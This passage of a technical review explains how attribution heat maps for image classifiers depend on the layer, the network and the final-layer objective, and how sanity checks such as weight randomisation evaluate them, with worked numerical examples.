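Another approach starts at a late layer and also explains the preprocessing. In *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) estimate which pixels in a particular image produced the activations at each grid position. They give each of these pixels a score and call the scored set the position's instance-specific effective receptive field (iERF).

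Their method for convolutional networks, Sharing Ratio Decomposition (SRD), treats all the channel values at one position as a list of numbers, v. If an earlier position contributed the list c to v, its share is:

share = (c · v) / (v · v)

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products. Suppose v is (3, 4), and two earlier positions contributed (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their shares are 9/25 = 0.36 and 16/25 = 0.64, which add up to 1. SRD repeats this calculation layer by layer back to the pixels. It then adds up the pixel maps of all the final grid positions, weighting each position by how much more it supports the class than it supports other classes on average.

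Kim and colleagues compared SRD with other methods on 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. Their results include maps at several resolutions, scored with the pointing game and with a faithfulness measure called fidelity. Higher is better on both:

| Method and grid | VGG16, pointing | VGG16, fidelity | ResNet-50, pointing | ResNet-50, fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, 7 × 7 | 0.945 | 0.175 | 0.946 | 0.128 |
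| LayerCAM, 7 × 7 | 0.869 | 0.175 | 0.934 | 0.128 |
| LayerCAM, 28 × 28 | 0.865 | 0.199 | 0.941 | 0.135 |
| SRD, 7 × 7 | 0.945 | 0.179 | 0.946 | 0.130 |
| SRD, 28 × 28 | 0.948 | 0.206 | 0.952 | 0.142 |
| SRD, 224 × 224 | 0.925 | 0.069 | 0.953 | 0.082 |

Changing LayerCAM's grid from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28 altered the pointing game result by only about three photographs for VGG16 and five for ResNet-50. Fidelity improved in both networks, so using an earlier layer does not necessarily make a map less faithful if the method suits that layer.

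SRD's fidelity also improved at 28 by 28, then fell sharply at the resolution of the image, although its pointing score for ResNet-50 stayed the same. Fidelity may have fallen because faithfulness tests tend to favour maps that highlight broad areas over maps that mark scattered pixels. The fall shows that a score can depend heavily on resolution even when the method and the network stay the same, but it does not prove that the finest maps marked the wrong pixels.

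### Finding the channels that matter at one layer

A heat map shows where the evidence is but not what pattern the layer detected there. Heat on a bird's chest could reflect the colour red at an early layer and the shape of the chest at a late one. Telling these apart requires looking at channels as well as positions.

Fong and colleagues adapted extremal perturbations, their search for the smallest part of an image that preserves the class score, to do this. At an inner layer, the mask has one value per channel instead of one per pixel. The search looks for the mask of a given size that maximises the raw class score:

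mₐ = the mask keeping a channels that maximises f_explain(m ⊗ A)

A stands for the layer's activation maps, and ⊗ multiplies each map by its channel's mask value. The researchers tried mask sizes from one channel to all 528 in a late-middle GoogLeNet layer with a 14 by 14 grid, then selected the smallest mask that preserved the original score.

The number of channels needed varied widely between photographs. In *Supplementary Materials for “Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks”* (2019), Fong and colleagues show results for 42 ImageNet photographs. One channel was enough for at least 17 of them, including an Italian greyhound, while a skunk took 80 channels and a fireboat 100.

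The network may normally rely on more than one channel, even if one is enough to preserve the score. With the other 527 channels close to zero, the later layers receive activations unlike any they received during training, so the fill problem also occurs inside the network. Removing channels that count against the class can also raise the score, so fewer channels are needed to reach the original value.

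To see what the selected channels represented, the researchers generated two images for each photograph, one optimised to reproduce all the layer's activations and the other to reproduce only those of the selected channels. Comparing the two shows which visual features the selection kept. They also averaged the masks for all validation photographs of a class and found channels that seemed highly specific to that class.

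The method can also produce a heat map by adding up the selected activation maps, but a channel that responds to two animals still highlights both. Fong and colleagues tested only one layer, so their results can't show whether the number of channels needed changes with depth.

### One image at early, middle and late layers

Two newer methods link concepts across layers. Mu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptFlow*, did this for two small convolutional networks. The first had three layers and separated odd from even handwritten digits. The second had five layers and separated carnivores from herbivores. Kim and colleagues did something similar for a ResNet-50. Their examples include these sequences:

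| Image | Earlier concepts | Later concepts | Final concept or class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 7 | Vertical stroke, curve | Cornered shape | Digit 7 |
| Seal | Black, furry | Tail, claw | Seal |
| House finch | Red | Bird chest | House finch |

These examples fit the general shift from colours and textures towards objects in deeper layers. They also suggest how heat maps of the same image might differ between layers. At an early layer, a good map for the house finch might mark scattered red patches. At a middle layer, it might mark parts of the bird, and at a late layer, it might show a single blob over the chest. The blob would not show whether the network had relied on the chest's colour or its shape.

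Kim and colleagues found that the concept "red" in a lower layer was crucial for identifying the finch, even though most of the photograph was grey background. "Red" contributed to the concept "bird chest" in a higher layer, which supported the finch class.

### How ConceptFlow links concepts

ConceptFlow first makes a picture of the pattern each filter has learned and overlays it on the input image. The network processes the altered image, and an added module scores the relevance of each concept on a fixed list. The list has 21 concepts for the digits and 49 for the animals, arranged in levels from simple to complex. The method records a pathway between two concepts if their scores for filters in neighbouring layers are strongly correlated across images.

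This correlation does not show that one concept produces the other. Images of a 7 also contain a corner, so both scores can rise together even if the first filter has no effect on the second. Also, the scores come from the whole network's output for an altered image, not directly from the activations of the filter's own layer.

Mu and colleagues therefore tested the pathways by removing the connections between their filters. In the digit network, removing about 30% of the connections this way reduced accuracy from 99.6% to around 50%, no better than guessing. When they removed connections outside the pathways, accuracy was still about 60% after nearly 95% were gone. This is good evidence that the method identifies important connections in that network, but not that the concept names describe them correctly.

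The animal network gave less clear results. Removing pathways reduced accuracy to as little as 40%, while the other ways of removing connections reduced it to about 60%. Mu and colleagues interpret a result below chance as a sign of damaged reasoning. But the two classes were split roughly 60 to 40, so a network that always chose the rarer class would also score about 40%. Both networks are also far smaller than a ResNet-50, and the researchers labelled the concepts themselves.

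### The concept graph of a ResNet-50

At each layer, Kim and colleagues group similar lists of channel values from many images and treat the centre of each group as a concept, so they do not need a prepared list of concepts. People can then look at the pixels that produced typical examples and give the concept a name, such as "red".

The concepts are the nodes of a graph, and the links show how much a concept at one layer contributes to a concept at a later one. Kim and colleagues calculate each link by applying IntGrad only to the part of the network between the two layers, whereas a Grad-CAM map explains everything after a single layer.

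They checked the links on 100 ImageNet photographs by removing earlier concepts in order of estimated importance and measuring how well the activations still matched the later concept. Of the several attribution methods they compared, IntGrad gave the order that made the match fall fastest, and also recover fastest when they added the concepts back.

The graph can help diagnose a mistake. In one example, the ResNet-50 classified a photograph of a tiger cat as a boxer dog. One route in the graph led from the lower half of the image through concepts for striped cats to "tiger cat", and another led from the upper half through boxer features to "boxer". Separate heat maps for the two classes could show the two halves of the image, but not which intermediate concepts led to each class.

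However, the graph describes a simplified version of the network. When Kim and colleagues rebuilt the channel values from their concepts, the remainder was 37% to 69% as large as the original values, depending on the layer. A link can be accurate for the rebuilt values and still miss something the real network used. The named sequences and the diagnosed mistake are also selected examples, so they don't show how often such explanations are correct.

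### What to report with a heat map

A heat map's caption should name the layer and give the size of its grid before enlargement, because readers can't judge the choice of layer without these details. "Grad-CAM for a ResNet-50" is incomplete because it doesn't show how much of the network the map explains. The caption should also name the class and specify whether the method used the raw score or the probability.

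Any processing after the calculation also matters, especially smoothing and removing negative values. For a mask-based map at an inner layer, the patch size should be given in grid positions, since a patch of five positions can cover most of an object. For a channel mask, the reader needs the number of channels kept and the total in the layer.

Researchers should also explain how they chose the layer. Localisation usually improves towards the end of the network, so choosing the layer whose map best fits the object favours late layers, regardless of what the network used to make its prediction. When comparing methods, researchers can show each at its usual layer and then all at the same layer, which separates the effect of the method from that of the layer.

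A complete caption might read: "Grad-CAM, end of conv5 in a ResNet-50, raw score for 'tabby cat', 7 by 7 grid enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels, negative values removed, no smoothing." If the conclusion depends on a small detail, a second map from an earlier layer can show whether the detail is still highlighted on a finer grid, provided the method used works at that layer. Hiding the detail in the image then tests its effect on the whole network.

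## How the explanation depends on the network being explained

A method can produce different heat maps for two networks even when it is applied at the same layer to the same photograph. Users want the maps to differ if the networks rely on different evidence, for instance if only one recognises huskies by the snow. They do not want the maps to differ because the method works worse on one network, or when the two networks have identical outputs.

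In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed an experiment in which the explanation should change with the network. They trained two networks on images that each contained a digit and a shape, one to name the digit and the other to name the shape. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, so each method's maps of the same image differed between the two networks.

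Nobody knows in advance which evidence a network uses in ordinary photographs. Researchers therefore often use a cruder check. They erase what the network has learned and see whether the explanation map changes.

### Replacing trained weights with random ones

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced this check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and made a new heat map. They then randomised the next layer as well, and continued towards the image until no trained weights were left. For an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. They also tested small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

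At each step, they compared the new map with the original. One measure was the rank correlation, which shows whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance. Another was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches. The main results were:

| Method | Effect of randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | The map changed |
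| Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Input times gradient (IxG) and integrated gradients (IntGrad) | The signs changed, but the object's outline stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel, to add fine detail. Both guided methods produced nearly the same map for a fully random network as for a trained one. Adebayo and colleagues compare them to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Edges often coincide with the parts of an object that a person would expect to matter, so a map that highlights them can look convincing.

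The results for IxG show why looking at a map isn't enough to tell whether it depends on the network's weights. Suppose three pixels have values 0, 0.9 and 0, and gradients 2, −3 and 1. IxG multiplies each value by its gradient, giving 0, −2.7 and 0. If random weights change the gradients to −1, 2 and 4, the result is 0, 1.8 and 0. The middle pixel now counts for the class instead of against it, but a map of absolute values still highlights only that pixel. The correlation between the signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

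Grad-CAM's result is less clear than the usual claim that it "passes". By SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. This may be partly because Grad-CAM enlarges a small grid into a smooth map, and two smooth maps can look alike within small patches even when their peaks are in different places.

In another test, the researchers kept the training procedure but shuffled the labels, so the network could only memorise its training images. They trained it until it classified more than 95% of those images correctly, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. The gradient maps changed substantially and the Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence, although the labels were unrelated to the digits' shapes.

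### Problems with the randomisation test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the randomisation test conflicts with tests of faithfulness. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three convolutional networks, and replaced the 30 most important patches of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) identified influential patches much better than the plain gradient, IxG or IntGrad. The randomisation test had ranked guided backpropagation below all three.

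One cause is that SSIM rewards noise. If σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances of a patch in the two maps, and σ_AB is their covariance, the part of the index that compares patterns is approximately:

2σ_AB / (σ²_A + σ²_B)

If both variances are 1 and the covariance is 0.6, this part is 0.6. If both maps consist of unrelated random numbers, the expected covariance and the similarity are both 0. A map of noise would therefore do extremely well on the test without explaining anything. Gradients in deep ReLU networks often resemble noise, which gives gradient-based maps an advantage.

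A map can also change little after partial randomisation because the network still has a lot in common with the original. The layers nearest the image keep their trained weights until the last steps of randomisation. If those layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, later layers can't use it, whatever their weights. A faithful map therefore gives the lake little relevance both before and after the later layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues saw this in a VGG-16 when they randomised only the layers after the twelfth. LRP still gave little relevance to grass and water and marked the outline of a fish.

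Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and the next layer has random weights. Binder and colleagues proved that when the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes more is about 3% or less. A region that strongly activates the trained layers will therefore usually stay prominent, even though the class score has changed.

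Shortcuts have a similar effect in ResNets. When the researchers randomised one convolution in the last stage of a ResNet-34, the raw scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the originals, because much of the information bypassed that layer. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network's output had not changed much either, but this would lower LRP's position in a ranking by sensitivity.

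Binder and colleagues accept that randomising a network should change its explanations. They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that show one. This is sound advice, although their own faithfulness test isn't neutral either. They acknowledge that blurred patches can distort a network's output, and several of them had helped to develop LRP.

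Their criticism also doesn't fully resolve the doubts about guided backpropagation. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random, so leftover trained layers can't explain the similarity. Yona and Greenfeld's images with two objects show that the method does respond to training in some tasks. When a photograph contains a single object, however, a user can't easily tell how much of the map depends on the network and how much on edges in the image.

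Researchers still use the test to support new methods. *SUNY* (2023), which presents a method for convolutional networks, shows how the maps of one photograph change as a VGG16 is randomised from the top. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low correlations between maps before and after randomisation, and takes them as a sign that the model uses the marked regions. A low correlation doesn't justify that conclusion, because random maps would also have a low correlation.

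### Mask-based methods and random weights

Adebayo and colleagues did not test any mask-based methods. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) introduces one and reports that the method's maps, and those of the methods it was compared with, broke down completely when all the weights were random. This evidence is limited because the experiment used a simple network and synthetic images, and randomised all the weights at once instead of layer by layer.

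There is also a theoretical reason to expect occlusion and RISE to pass. They use only the network's outputs, so their maps can stay the same only if the network responds to the masked images in much the same way as before, in which case an unchanged map is correct. A fully random network's outputs would probably vary little between masks, and rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 would turn these small differences into meaningless hot spots.

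The argument is weaker for methods that get part of their map from something other than the network. LIME often uses superpixels, whose borders stay the same when the network is random, so two LIME maps can look related even if their values are not.

The Explainer that Stalder and colleagues trained to predict masks is a more extreme case, because once trained it needs only the image. Randomising the classifier without retraining the Explainer would leave the mask unchanged. The Explainer therefore needs retraining whenever the classifier's weights change substantially, though the unchanged mask wouldn't prove that the original was wrong.

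### Rankings across networks, datasets and checkpoints

A method can pass the randomisation test and still work better on some networks than on others. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this affects comparisons between methods. Its benchmark, Meta-Rank, covers eight methods, six convolutional network designs and four datasets (satellite images, food, ImageNet and scenes). Seven of the methods trace the output back to the pixels, and the eighth is Guided Grad-CAM. The benchmark does not include ordinary Grad-CAM or any mask-based method.

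The researchers tested 13 of the 24 possible combinations of network and dataset. For each one, they removed pixels starting once with the most important and once with the least important, which made 26 test cases. They ranked the eight methods in each case and compared the rankings, calling a rank correlation above 0.8 strong. That is a fairly strict standard for eight methods, because the correlation would be only 0.76 if the best method dropped to fifth place and the others kept their order.

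| What changed between two rankings | Strong correlations |
|---|---|
| Network design | 2 of 18 |
| Dataset | 5 of 18 |
| Order of removing pixels | 0 of 9 |

LRP, for example, ranked last for an Inception-v4 on ImageNet but did much better for a ResNet-18 and a VGG-19 on the same dataset. The researchers also tried ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours, on four of the cases. None of the correlations between those rankings was strong.

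This doesn't prove that the methods' faithfulness varies that much. Some of the methods are closely related, so tiny differences in score can change their ranking. The fill problem may also affect each network differently. Duan and colleagues hope this bias will partly cancel out over many cases, but a bias that favours the same kind of map in most networks would not cancel.

The combined list of all 26 rankings puts IxG first, IntGrad second and guided backpropagation sixth. In Binder and colleagues' test with blurred patches, however, guided backpropagation clearly beat both. An overall ranking is therefore a poor guide to which method is best for a particular network, or even to which will do best on a different faithfulness test.

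The rankings were much more stable within a single training run. In Duan and colleagues' example, a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images, the ranking of the methods at epochs 100 and 150 was nearly the same as at epoch 200, and the ranking at epoch 50 differed only slightly more. This held for both orders of removing pixels.

Part of this stability may come from the training schedule, which gradually lowered the learning rate. If the schedule covers all 200 epochs, the rate at epoch 150 is about 15% of its starting value, so the weights change little after that. The result also doesn't cover the first epochs, when a network's units can change most.

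Someone who has to choose a method before training ends can use this result by comparing the candidates on a checkpoint from the current run, once accuracy has begun to level off, and briefly repeating the comparison on the finished network. This is a better guide than a published ranking for another network design or dataset. The checkpoint's heat maps are not safe to reuse, because a method's map of a photograph can change completely when the network starts to use different evidence, even if the method's rank stays the same.

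### Batch normalisation and smoothed maps

Batch normalisation seems to stop IxG maps from benefiting from a blur. Rao and colleagues found that wider blurs improved the localisation of input-level IxG maps on a VGG11, but not systematically on a ResNet-18. The two designs differ in many ways, so they also tested a VGG11 with batch normalisation. It behaved like the ResNet-18, which suggests that the normalisation explains the difference, rather than shortcuts or depth. The extended study found the same pattern with a VGG19, a VGG19 with batch normalisation and a ResNet-152.

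Blurring can help because, in a network built from convolutions, ReLU and pooling, the IxG values for all the pixels add up to the raw class score, apart from the constants that the layers add. Individual pixels have erratic positive and negative values, but a wide blur averages them into something close to each region's net contribution. In one of Rao and colleagues' examples, the unblurred VGG19 map had heat around both a dog and a wolf. After a blur 129 pixels wide, only the dog had positive heat.

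Their explanation for the failure is that batch normalisation can change the signs of these contributions, because it subtracts a channel's average from each value. Suppose a channel has an average of 5 and a value of 3 at one position, and the next layer multiplies it by 2. Without normalisation, the position contributes 6. After the subtraction, its value is −2, so it contributes −4. If the layer also adds a constant of 10, the output is still 6, but IxG, which multiplies values by gradients, now marks the position as negative evidence. The positive part is now in the constant, which IxG doesn't assign to any position. Averaging can't restore the lost signs.

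This fits the results, but Rao and colleagues tested whether normalisation matters, not whether signs are the reason. In the usual order of layers, ReLU follows the normalisation and removes negative values before the next convolution, so the sign changes don't pass straight through the network. The constants may matter more. Measuring how much of the raw score the pixel values account for, with and without normalisation, would help to settle this.

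The simplest solution for users is to blur IntGrad maps instead, since blurring improved these on the ResNet-18 as well. LRP has a different problem, which comes from batch normalisation. A programmer can merge each normalisation step into a neighbouring layer or treat it as a separate convolution. Both versions of the network give the same outputs, but LRP can distribute the heat differently in each.

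### Changing only the final layer

Even the way the last layer is trained can change a heat map. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) froze every layer of already trained networks except the last, then trained a new final layer to recognise ImageNet classes, once with cross-entropy, the usual objective for classifiers, and once with binary cross-entropy. The networks included a ResNet-50 trained on labels, one trained with CLIP and three trained without labels, using MoCov2, BYOL and DINO.

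Cross-entropy depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to the weights of every class leaves these unchanged, but it can change the heat map. Suppose channel 1 has a value of 2 on a cat at the left of an image, and channel 2 has a value of 1 on a dog at the right. The "cat" class has weights of 3 and 0 for the two channels, and the "dog" class has 0 and 3. Adding 9 to both classes' weights for channel 2 gives these class activation maps:

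| Map | Left (cat) | Right (dog) | Raw score (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat", original weights | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| "Dog", original weights | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| "Cat", shifted weights | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| "Dog", shifted weights | 0 | 12 | 12 |

The score for "cat" is 3 higher than the score for "dog" in both versions, so the probabilities are identical. But with the shifted weights, the "cat" map has its highest values on the dog. Gairola and colleagues built two final layers that are equivalent in this way for a real network. In GridPG, the test with grids of photographs, an LRP map scored 65.7% with one layer and 11.9% with the other.

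Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so training penalises a layer that raises the scores of the wrong classes. These are some of the GridPG scores for ordinary ResNet-50 networks, in percent:

| Method | Earlier training | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Labels | 16 | 42 |
| IntGrad | Labels | 14 | 28 |
| LRP | Labels | 9 | 32 |
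| LRP | CLIP | 19 | 51 |
| LRP | BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| LRP | MoCov2 | 50 | 80 |
| LRP | DINO | 52 | 92 |
| Score-CAM | BYOL | 38.1 | 40.5 |
| Score-CAM | MoCov2 | 52.6 | 54.4 |
| Score-CAM | DINO | 44.2 | 55.9 |

Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point for the network trained on labels and the three self-supervised ones. LIME, the mask-based method in the study, also improved with every kind of pretraining, although Gairola and colleagues show the size of the gains only in a graph. They also classify Score-CAM as perturbation-based, and its gains were small except with DINO.

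Grad-CAM improved greatly on the network trained on labels but not consistently on the ordinary self-supervised networks. Gairola and colleagues point to earlier findings that Grad-CAM can focus on the background in such networks. Grad-CAM's 16% score with cross-entropy is also surprisingly low. It is below the 25% a uniform map would score and inconsistent with Rao and colleagues' results for ordinary classifiers. The 26-point gain may therefore reflect one poorly suited final layer more than the improvement most users would see.

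Switching the final layer's objective to binary cross-entropy raised the LRP scores by 18 to 40 points, but the scores still differed by up to 60 points between networks, from 32% for the network trained on labels to 92% for DINO. These results don't support Gairola and colleagues' conclusion that the training of the final layer matters more than the earlier training of the network.

The gains also depend on the test. In a vision transformer trained on labels, the new objective raised the GridPG score of one transformer-specific method by 15.7 points, but on single photographs the share of the method's heat inside the labelled box rose only from 71.0% to 72.1%. A grid contains several classes, so heat that is not specific to a class lowers the score much more there. In tests that removed pixels from the photographs, only LRP improved consistently on ordinary ResNet-50 networks.

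A larger final classifier helped in some cases. Using three B-cos layers, which encourage weights to align with their inputs, raised the GridPG score of IntGrad on the DINO network from 70% to 89% and accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Ordinary layers also made the classifier more accurate, but often made the maps worse.

Some of this dependence on the final layer is clearly unwanted, because two final layers that always give the same probabilities should not get different explanations of those probabilities. RISE avoids the problem when it uses the probability as its class score. With class activation maps, a user can avoid it by subtracting the average weights of all the classes from each class's weights. In the example, this gives the "cat" class weights of 1.5 and −1.5 in both versions, and only the cat is hot after ReLU.

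Final layers trained with different objectives also produce different outputs. The new layer may rely more on evidence specific to one class, in which case the heat map should change. But the map may also change only because the layer expresses the same decision differently, and GridPG scores can't distinguish the two cases. Anyone who uses heat maps to compare self-supervised networks should therefore train all the final layers with the same objective, or use a method such as LaFAM or RELAX that needs no final layer.
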